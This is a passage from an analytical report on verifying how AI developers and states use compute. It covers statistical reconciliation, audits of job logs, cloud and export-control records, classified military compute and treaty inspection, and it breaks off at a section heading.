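If a developer hides the same amount of compute every quarter, evidence against it can build up. How fast depends on the type of error. Random errors vary from one account to the next and average out. Systematic errors, such as a wrong assumption about what a megawatt figure covers, push every account in the same direction. After n quarters, the average residual has a standard error of

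√(random error² ÷ n + systematic error²).

The table applies this to the invented developer and gives the smallest amount of compute, hidden continuously, that the analyst could reliably detect.

| Quarters of accounts | All errors random | Half the variance systematic | All errors systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403,000 | 403,000 | 403,000 |
| 4 | 201,000 | 319,000 | 403,000 |
| 16 | 101,000 | 294,000 | 403,000 |

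Even in the first column, which is the most favourable, detecting one run of 10²⁶ FLOP every quarter would take about 40 years of accounts. That column is also unrealistic, because most of the uncertainty in public estimates comes from assumptions that an analyst would reuse each time.

Epoch AI recently corrected a systematic error that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its data on chip owners, it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Rerunning the simulation would never have revealed this. Such errors are easier to find by comparing the total with separate data, such as Epoch AI's data on chip sales, which the corrected total matches more closely.

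An inspector could split a yearly account into months, or a large fleet into individual sites. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, by Avenhaus and Jaech, examines this kind of split for nuclear plants. According to Sandia National Laboratories' summary, splitting the account does not improve the chance of detecting a slow loss and may reduce it. For a fixed period and false-alarm rate, the best test uses the total for the whole period. Smaller accounts can still show where or when a loss happened.

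Shorter reporting periods would make a short burst of hidden training much easier to see. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would take an OpenAI-sized fleet 40 hours, which is 0.46% of a year but 12% of the fortnightly period that Dean and Larsen suggest. The developer could make the run harder to see by spreading it over the year.

Rapid growth adds timing errors. In a fleet that quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, capacity rises by about 12% a month. An analyst who dates the new chips one month too early would overestimate year-end capacity by more than 200,000 H100e. To keep the standard error at 0.14%, the analyst would have to know the dates to within about nine hours.

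Public dates are much less accurate than that. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its data centre database pushed back the date when OpenAI's Abilene campus would reach 600 MW, from 1 April to late May, after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was running. Anyone using the earlier date would have credited OpenAI with buildings that weren't ready.

A constant percentage error also matters more as a fleet grows. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled again and the percentage error stayed the same, the smallest detectable gap would rise to about 3.8 million H100e, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still take the same amount of compute.

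### What to ask when a gap appears

The US nuclear rules are a useful model for what to do after an alarm. Under the eCFR, a plant can treat an alarm as resolved if it finds a clerical or calculation error that clearly caused it, identifies another specific cause, or shows that no material is missing, but it can't do so just by saying that its measurements are uncertain.

A reviewer who finds a gap in a compute account should check the ordinary explanations first. Two companies may have listed the same rented chips. Someone may have compared IT power with facility power, or a year-end fleet with a yearly average. The capacity figure and the declared workloads may cover different dates. Any of these errors could produce a gap of hundreds of thousands of H100e without anyone cheating.

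The reviewer should next compare the residual with the developer's earlier ones, as the US rules require plants to do with an unusual difference. A jump from 2% to 12% in one quarter needs a specific explanation, such as a new data centre that opened late. A steady 10% looks more like a flaw in the method, but it could also be steady covert training. US plants correct their books for known measurement biases, but a reviewer who simply subtracted the usual 10% from every account would also erase the evidence of cheating. The reviewer should therefore correct for a bias only after finding its cause independently, for example by testing a power meter against a known load.

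The developer will usually offer an explanation, and the reviewer should ask how much of the gap it accounts for. In January 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative discrepancy of 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal casings of spent fuel. Lyman questions how anyone could have calculated such precise amounts, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. A developer could similarly reclassify 100,000 H100e as failed experiments after an auditor complained. Job logs and repair tickets from before the complaint would be far more convincing than a new estimate of slack.

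The reviewer should also ask the developer to preserve those logs immediately, and should set a deadline for an answer. Under the US rules, a plant that can't resolve an alarm within the approved time must notify the regulator within 24 hours, or on the next working day if there is a weekend or holiday in between. Without deadlines, gaps can go unresolved for years, as the one at the Tokai fuel plant did.

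Even a large and growing loss can take a long time to show up. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the plant's accountants first noticed an anomaly eight months after the leak began. The safety instruments, several of which weren't working, had not yet detected the leak.

A residual well below zero also needs explaining, because it means the developer has declared more work than its known chips could have done. The analyst may have underestimated the fleet or the chips' efficiency, or the developer may have exaggerated its inference. The declared work may also be genuine, with some of it run on chips that nobody has counted.

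## Auditing with access to the developer's own records

An outsider can only compare totals, and a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP is smaller than the uncertainty in those totals. An auditor with access to the developer's job logs, invoices and contracts can check individual entries. If the auditor drew about 650 entries a year (25 a fortnight) at random from the log of an OpenAI-sized fleet, weighted by H100e-hours, there would be a 95% chance of drawing part of such a run. Compressing the run into 40 hours would not help the developer, because that fortnight's 25 entries would have a 96% chance of including part of it. The auditor would still have to recognise that the entry was false.

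### The VCAD procedure

Dean and Larsen set out the most detailed plan for such a log. Every entry gives the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours, along with other fields that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Customer inference | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
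| Internal inference | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring (such as checks for misuse) | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, and the workloads it monitors |

Transcripts are missing for customers with zero-retention terms. In the mock-up that accompanies the plan, a user called rlopez runs evals.py on a dataset called rl-envs-v2, using 12,400 GB200-hours. The program's name suggests an evaluation, but the dataset's name suggests reinforcement-learning tasks. An auditor looking for agent training would want to know whether the scores were later used to update a model's weights.

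The developer then converts all the hours to one unit. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53, the rlopez job comes to about 31,400 H100e-hours. The choice of ratio can change the reported shares. Suppose a developer splits its compute equally between research on GB200s and customer service on H100s. If it counted each GB200 as 2.0 H100e instead of 2.53, the reported research share would fall from 50% to 44%. Dean and Larsen want the ratios published so that outsiders can spot such changes.

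Next, the developer uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs as capabilities work or other work. Capabilities work means anything that makes AI systems more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training better models, and internal inference that supports any of these. The developer also estimates how much compute sat idle.

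The result is an allocation like the one below. The percentages are for an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work. The last column applies the "before" percentages to a fleet of 1.743 million H100e.

| Use | No pacing | With pacing | H100e, no pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers only | 19% | 51% | 331,000 |
| Serving customers, then training on the results | 2% | 1% | 35,000 |
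| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | 70,000 |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% | 1,116,000 |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% | 70,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 122,000 |

Agent training would fall under capabilities R&D, along with most of what a frontier developer does, so a regulator couldn't tell from the published percentages whether a company had kept a promise to train only narrow systems. The regulator would need the auditor to go back to the job entries and check.

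The public report would also cover the method, the estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. The draw is a strong check on one kind of false label. A 10²⁶ FLOP run disguised as "other R&D" would take up 11.5% of that category in the first column, so 30 draws would include part of it 97% of the time. With pacing, the category is bigger and the chance falls to 72%. But the developer writes the descriptions, so someone has to compare them with the code. A run disguised as customer inference would never enter the draw.

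Finally, an outside auditor checks the report, including whether it leaves out any chips.

### The 6% claim

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when a company is under strong pressure to cheat.

The 6% figure is a forecast of how well a proposed system would work, not an error rate measured in real audits. The people who proposed it published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. Before relying on the figure, a regulator should test it, for example by having a team hide known jobs in a developer's log and measuring how much compute the auditors miss.

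If the error is 6% of all compute, it is 13 times the 0.46% that a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs, or about 105,000 H100e in a fleet the size of OpenAI's. If it is 6% of capabilities R&D compute alone, it would still be 67,000 H100e, enough for eight such runs a year.

The proposal is meant to slow AI development, and for that purpose 6% could be quite good. In the example with pacing, capabilities work takes 20% of compute, including the customer conversations that the company trains on. A company that secretly used another 6% would be at 26%, still far below the 66% it started from. The audit could therefore show that a company had slowed down a lot without showing that it had trained no agents.

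### Starting from someone else's records

Financial auditors test separately whether recorded items are real and whether any items are missing from the records. An auditor can do the first test by drawing entries from the log and checking that the chips exist. To find chips missing from the log, the auditor has to start with evidence from outside it and look for the matching entry.

Cloud providers and chip vendors have some of that evidence. The auditor should write to them directly to ask for serial numbers, handover dates and billed hours, and they should reply directly to the auditor, not through the developer. The auditor should also write to providers that the developer says it doesn't use, because a developer with a secret contract is unlikely to name that provider.

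In a physical count, the auditor should pick serial numbers from the register and look for the machines, then pick machines from the floor and look for them in the register. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 1.8% of the machines in known data centres. If that share were unregistered, about 165 random picks from the floor would have a 95% chance of including at least one unregistered machine. The count would miss machines in buildings the auditor hasn't been told about.

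Bank payments might reveal rented chips that a developer hasn't declared. Renting 8,000 H100s for a year at $1.45 an hour each costs about $102 million, or $8.5 million a month. That would be too small to notice in Anthropic's total compute bill, which was running at more than $3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. But a monthly payment of that size to an unfamiliar supplier would stand out in a list of individual bank payments. The auditor would trace each large payment to an invoice, then to a contract, a handover record and finally the chips' entries in the job log. Any payment that can't be traced to chips in the log needs an explanation. The auditor also has to read the contracts, because developers can pay for compute with credits or shares, which don't show up as bank payments.

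### Cloud providers as witnesses

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers keep records for regulators, check what their customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They compare the records providers hold, or could hold, by how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
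|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Hardware rented and hours used | Amount of compute, and roughly what it could do | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and network traffic | Amount and type of work | By changing the workload, which would probably slow it down |
| Activity of individual chips | Amount and type of work | In the same way, and only some providers collect it |
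| Code and data | Exactly what ran | Providers don't normally see it |

The billing records are the most useful for reconciliation because they already exist, are hard to fake, and show the largest single workload the customer could have run. Providers are a less reliable source on what the computing was used for. Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart in research tests, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

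Audits are also harder when the developer owns its cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such providers, so that an AI company can't escape by calling its use internal. That would produce the records, but at Google or SpaceX they would come from the company being audited. The auditor would have to rely more on chip vendors, utilities and physical counts.

### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

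Money launderers split large cash transactions into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine how AI developers could hide training runs in a similar way. A developer could train a model in stages, moving the partly trained weights from one cloud account to the next. It could also split the training across several accounts that run at the same time and exchange updates, or disguise it as another workload, such as weather simulation.

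In the first of their method's two stages, the provider compares each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and one above only one or two counts as possible training. To catch pieces of a larger run, they suggest setting the first threshold at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold they use as an example.

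The provider or a central body then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined operations or the combined speed is too high, an inspector examines the jobs. Speed matters because a patient developer could split a training run into pieces that each stay below any limit. The speed limit would be low enough that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train without exceeding it. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run over three years, the limit would be about the speed of 2,700 H100s.

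Seferis and Fist argue that attempts to disguise training will fail because a developer can add fake traffic or pointless calculations to a training job but can't remove the operations that training needs. They admit one exception, which is training split into pieces that barely communicate with each other. Researchers had cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers.

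Reinforcement learning may already be close to that exception. Accounts that generate rollouts don't need to communicate with one another, and they send back only text. They must regularly download new weights, and a provider could measure that traffic. But even then, neither limit would apply to the run of 100 billion active parameters in the earlier example, because it used about 1,050 H100s for six weeks and its total operations were far below 10²⁶.

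The method is also of little use for monitoring a large tenant. OpenAI is always above 2,700 H100s, so it would be permanently flagged. The method is better suited to finding front companies, but providers would have to know who ultimately owns each customer and share that information. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers could host a frontier run. At the end of 2025, companies other than the five largest owners held 29% of the world's AI compute, so a hidden run might well use a provider outside the scheme.

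### What could still go wrong

A developer could obtain compute without paying for it, so its bank statements wouldn't show it. A friendly investor might rent the chips through another company, or a partner might run the training and hand over the weights. Cloud providers' ownership checks offer some protection, as does asking staff where new models came from. Dean and Larsen single out external compute as an attack that doesn't require explicit deception, and recommend that companies state outright that they aren't using it. Lifland adds that a company could do research with another company's public models. An auditor would find payments for those models under software or services, not under compute.

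Even honest people will disagree about what counts as development compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) examines how to count it in a way that is practical and hard to game but doesn't discourage responsible risk management. Counting safety tests towards a cap would give a developer a reason to run fewer of them, while exempting them would give it a reason to label other experiments as safety tests.

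Dean and Larsen propose counting anything with a capabilities benefit, and they argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can get large benefits from work outside it. Large-scale relabelling would also be visible. If the imaginary company moved a tenth of its capabilities R&D into "other R&D", that category would rise from 4% to more than 10%.

AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the dispute. A company would have to use at least a set share of its compute, such as 25%, for safety work and publish nearly all the code and outputs. The auditor would check only that the company had published them. Few companies would want to count valuable capabilities research as safety work, because they would have to share it with competitors. This works for safety research, but it would be a poor way to supervise a company that trains protein models, because the company may have good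 commercial or security reasons to keep its code and outputs private.

Executives may lie, and staff may run projects the executives don't know about. Dean and Larsen accept both risks. They hope legal liability would at least make chief executives and boards check the figures before signing them. That is plausible when more junior staff are hiding the work. Liability does less to deter a chief executive who ordered the training, and an auditor would then depend on outside records and on employees willing to talk.

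Developers will probably object most strongly that the log would expose trade secrets, since it lists their experiments. The public doesn't need to see the log, and Lifland regards even the public percentages as desirable but less necessary than the verification. Auditors could read the sensitive entries on the developer's premises. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, on audits that don't require developers to share their models with the auditors. Heim and colleagues suggest using secure areas inside chips to prove particular facts about a workload, but say these techniques still need validation in real data centres.

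Cost is a weaker objection. If checking one entry took an auditor a day, 650 entries would take about three people a year. If the auditors recognised only one false entry in four, they would need 2,600 checks and about twelve people. Counts, confirmations and software might multiply the cost several times, but it would still be tiny compared with a compute bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter.

### Compute caps or deployment lags

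The rule determines what the auditor has to prove. A compute cap limits the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. A deployment lag requires a company to do its AI research with older models, such as those at least nine months old. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly accelerating AI research) by a year.

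elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has longer-term benefits. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers blocking internal deployment, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives some support to caps. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra research compute. One of the models behind the argument is

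software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this formula, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% of a fixed fleet would reduce progress to 58% of its former rate if labour stayed the same. A company that cheated by using 26% would progress at 66% of its former rate, so most of the slowdown would remain. However, the exponents are rough, and a growing fleet would offset part of the cut.

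A lag is easier to check in the log, because the auditor can compare the date of each internal job with the date the named model finished training. The auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as capabilities research, but still needs a full account of the compute. A lag is less useful for finding covert agent training, because a developer could train an agent, leave it unused for nine months and still comply.

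### What the law compels

No law yet requires a developer to publish a verified account of its compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to offering a place to publish one. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it prohibits materially false statements about their compliance. Dean and Larsen want companies to put the compute report in that framework first, then move it somewhere that carries real liability. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate.

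SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. A company that has trained one model above the threshold must still have a framework, but the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model wouldn't apply to its models below the threshold.

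The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Providers must document the compute and energy they used for training, and the EU's AI Office can ask for the documents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties apply to models on the EU market and don't require providers to account for all their chips. They probably wouldn't cover an agent that a developer trained secretly and kept for internal use.

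Securities law carries heavier penalties for lying. A company that misleads investors about material facts can face lawsuits and, if the deception was deliberate, its executives can face prosecution. Anthropic has already included a breakdown of its compute bill in a share-sale filing. But these penalties apply only to material facts, and for a company without steady profits, financial auditors often treat errors below 0.5% to 1% of revenue as too small to matter to investors. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even the lower threshold would be $166 million, more than the $102 million cost of a hidden run.

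The United States briefly had a rule closer to an inventory. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location of any computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues hoped to build on this requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Its replacement is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes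 the agreement in many ways as a step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The terms Duball describes don't include counting compute, so the promised audits will include access to the job logs only if the auditors' contracts provide for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not listed as signatories, though their billing records would be among the best evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

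## State-owned and military compute

An auditor who questions a cloud provider or chip vendor relies on the company being free to answer. If the chips belong to a state or are used for its secret military work, the government can forbid a reply. The government also controls, or can classify, most of the other records an auditor would use.

### What disappears

Audited accounts are the first evidence an analyst loses when compute is military or run by an intelligence agency. The United States publishes the yearly totals of its two intelligence budgets, together roughly $100 billion, but keeps nearly all the detail secret. The $102 million cost of a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run is about 0.1% of that. The Pentagon publishes more, but it failed every annual audit from 2018 to 2024. China publishes a defence total with very little breakdown. Secrecy matters more than state ownership. China Mobile and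 China Telecom are state-owned, but they are also listed companies with audited accounts, so an analyst can study their capital spending much as they would Meta's.

Prices also become an unreliable guide to how much compute a state has. El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million. It has 44,544 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. An analyst who divided the cost by $36,000 per H100e would expect about 16,700 H100e and miss more than 27,000, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A ministry that buys from a company its government controls can set any price.

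An intelligence agency that runs models for its own analysts has no customer revenue, so an inspector would have no bills to compare with the amount of inference it declares. A developer's free users also generate no bills, but outsiders can estimate how many of them there are, which they cannot do for the agency's analysts.

Electricity records are a bit more durable, but a military base can run its computers on the same grid connection as the rest of the base, or generate its own power. In China, state-owned companies run almost the entire grid, so the utility that holds the records answers to the same government as the chips' owner. American utilities are mostly independent of the federal government, though they can sign confidentiality agreements with it.

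Suppliers are the last outside source of evidence about state-owned and military compute, but they are not always independent or free to talk. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips, has state shareholders. The Pentagon has no such stake in Nvidia or Amazon, but employees who work on classified sites hold security clearances and could go to prison for describing those sites.

### Estimating China's supply

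With no records from the owner, an analyst has to start with the whole country:

chips available = domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad − failures

Subtracting known civilian use then gives an upper limit on what the state could be using in secret. For China, every term is uncertain.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of them that year. Independent estimates were higher, and those from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by 50%. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Some of the disagreement arises because each 910C combines two separately made pieces of silicon, and some figures count the pieces while others count finished chips.

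The supply of high-bandwidth memory provides a cross-check on chip counts. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs eight stacks, which few companies can make. SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei could exceed that only by using stockpiled or smuggled memory. A 10% error in the number of stacks would change the limit by 25,000 chips, and an outsider's estimate would probably be off by more than that.

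Legal imports leave the best records. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy before then was an estimated one-sixth as powerful. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must show that the computing power they send to China won't exceed 50% of what they ship to US customers. BIS therefore receives figures for both sets of shipments.

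Smuggling is much harder to measure. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that chips are indisputably being diverted to China but that the exact volume is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If every chip were equivalent to an H100, the 130,000 chips between the low and median estimates would be enough for 16 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

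Press reports of individual deals give only a minimum for compute rented abroad, because some deals never reached the press and American export law did not require anyone to report them. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to most of a group of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan. The whole group would amount to about 34,000 H100e.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

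Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could rent advanced chips from a local company without a licence. It had needed a licence to receive the chips itself since 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing.

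Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores

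1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS tried to close the obvious loopholes. Data centres that share work and data as a unified whole count as a single data centre. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

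Checks on customers produce the most useful records for reconciliation. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. For H200s going to China, the January rule already required applicants to list remote users in seven countries, including China and Russia, and required an independent laboratory to test each shipment, according to BIS.

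Together, these records should let the US government identify the owner, location and main foreign users of many chips that previously appeared only in a vendor's sales total, but they don't require anyone to log what those users ran. A customer could also stay below the threshold. The example agent run of 1.05 million H100-hours would take 758 H100s about eight weeks. Eleven unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, could supply enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year. Dividing the training between them would be difficult, though rollouts would be the easiest part to divide.

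The exemption for commercial recommender systems is another weakness, because an operator could avoid the licence requirement entirely by falsely labelling a training cluster as a recommender system.

The disclosure is also one-sided, because the US government will learn more about Chinese companies' overseas compute while the Chinese government gets no list of the chips that American companies run for the Pentagon.

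### Classified compute in the United States and its allies

The American government gets much of its computing from the same companies that serve AI developers. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering everything from public data to top-secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. With current chips, that would be between 0.8 and 1.6 million H100e, depending on which chips Amazon uses and whether the 1.3 GW includes cooling. Amazon didn't say how it would divide the capacity between its ordinary government cloud and its secret and top-secret ones.

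Allies are making similar arrangements. Australia agreed in 2024 to spend at least A$2 billion on a top-secret cloud that Amazon would build. Britain, by contrast, publishes the size of Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100.

A government can also move a publicly documented machine to classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory originally used Venado, which has 2,560 of the same chips, for open research, but moved it to a classified network in 2025 and ran OpenAI's models on it. An outsider would still know how many chips it had, but could no longer check what they were used for. China's leading supercomputing centres have also become less open, and stopped submitting their fastest machines to the Top500, an international ranking based on voluntary reports.

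Military contracts with AI developers are weak evidence of compute use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer spent all $200 million renting H100s at $1.45 an hour, it would get about 15,700 for a year, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But $200 million is a ceiling, and the contracts also pay for software and staff. The developer might also supply only the model, for the customer to run on government computers.

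These arrangements can make a commercial fleet impossible to reconcile. Suppose a cloud company buys 2 million H100e and installs 100,000 of them in an isolated hall for an intelligence agency. All 2 million appear in the company's capital spending and in the vendors' sales, but the job logs for the hall are secret. A civilian auditor would be unable to account for 5% of the fleet, and the company could truthfully say that the law prevents it from explaining the gap. A dishonest company with a small classified hall could give the same explanation for its own hidden training.

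Ordinary government work causes a different problem. An agency can run unclassified jobs on the same machines the public uses, perhaps under an account name that doesn't identify it. If staff later move the project to a classified data hall, the auditor sees only that a customer has left.

A government could certify how many chips each classified hall contains without disclosing what the chips are used for. An auditor with a security clearance could check the count and tell the civilian auditor how much to subtract. The civilian accounts would then balance, but a separate inspector would still have to check the classified chips.

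### What still leaves a trace

A state can classify its chip purchases, but it still needs factories to make the chips and electricity and cooling to run them. The table shows how much each of these can reveal about hidden compute.

| Evidence | What it limits | Precision | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory factories | A country's total supply | Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50% | Old stock and smuggled chips |
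| Grid connections | The power available to a site | Good if the site has its own meter | Small sites, shared connections and private generators |
| Buildings and cooling equipment | The capacity of a known site | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time | Many sites below 100 MW |
| Waste heat | Whether a site is running | Poor for measuring how much | Small sites, or large ones cooled by a river |

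Factory evidence is the hardest to avoid because very few plants can make advanced chips, but a manufacturer may not know who its real customer is. Chips that a Chinese intermediary ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC later turned up in Huawei products.

Grid records usually leave out sites below a certain size. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) describes a plan by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, to register the owners and operators of large computing sites. In August 2026 NERC raised the threshold to about 50 MW. Finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months takes a 46 MW site, which would probably have to register once cooling is included. Spread over a year, the same run would need less than 12 MW, far below the threshold.

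The same year-long run on Huawei's chips would draw about 17 MW, judging by Epoch AI's figures for the company's data centre at Horinger. That demand would make a Chinese site slightly easier to find than an American one, but a large factory or a military base can easily use as much electricity.

A site drawing 14 MW would warm a stream flowing at one cubic metre a second by about 3°C, which a thermal camera might well detect. In a river a thousand times larger, the warming would be 0.003°C. An underground site would still need pipes or vents, but inspectors would have to know where to look for them.

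Intelligence agencies have better sources than the public does, including intercepted messages and informers. Some supporters of a chip-reduction deal think these agencies could count a rival's chips to within 5%. That would be much more accurate than the public estimates for China, though it may be optimistic. Even a 5% error matters. If a deal required a country to destroy 90% of its chips, and inspectors had missed 5% of them, the country would keep 14.5% of its original stock instead of 10%.

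### Declared sites and counted chips

Under treaty proposals, direct inspection would replace the missing records. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The example agent run, at 4 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval.

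Countries would first have to find the existing chips. The draft combines supply records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one side demands to see a site it suspects. Owners would then move their chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, using cameras and spot counts.

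No one could keep more than 16 H100e together outside these facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The cluster would draw only about 23 kW, too little for satellites or utilities to detect, so enforcing the limit would depend on tracking the chips. A state that wanted 8,000 hidden H100s would need 500 such clusters, and each one would add people who could reveal the secret.

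Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored sites to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips could later reduce the number of visits. Until then, inspectors would have to distinguish rollouts from other inference while a government helped to disguise the rollouts.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that indirect monitoring is hard to make robust against an opponent, especially as training methods improve. The *Summary* favours research on secure chips. A separate monitoring device would also have to be secure, but could be easier to make than an advanced AI chip because it would do less.

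Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, see no need to wait for new technology and suggest that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Auditors would probably catch a large violation inside those companies, but they could do little about a military laboratory that trained its own agents unless the two governments opened it to them as well.

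US and Chinese researchers agree to some extent on how to proceed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, looks for ways to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. A claim that a certain hall holds 10,000 chips is much easier to verify than a promise to develop AI responsibly. The paper treats oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches to verification, and says that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with governments and industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances, though some would require major investment in new equipment.

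### Checking where chips are

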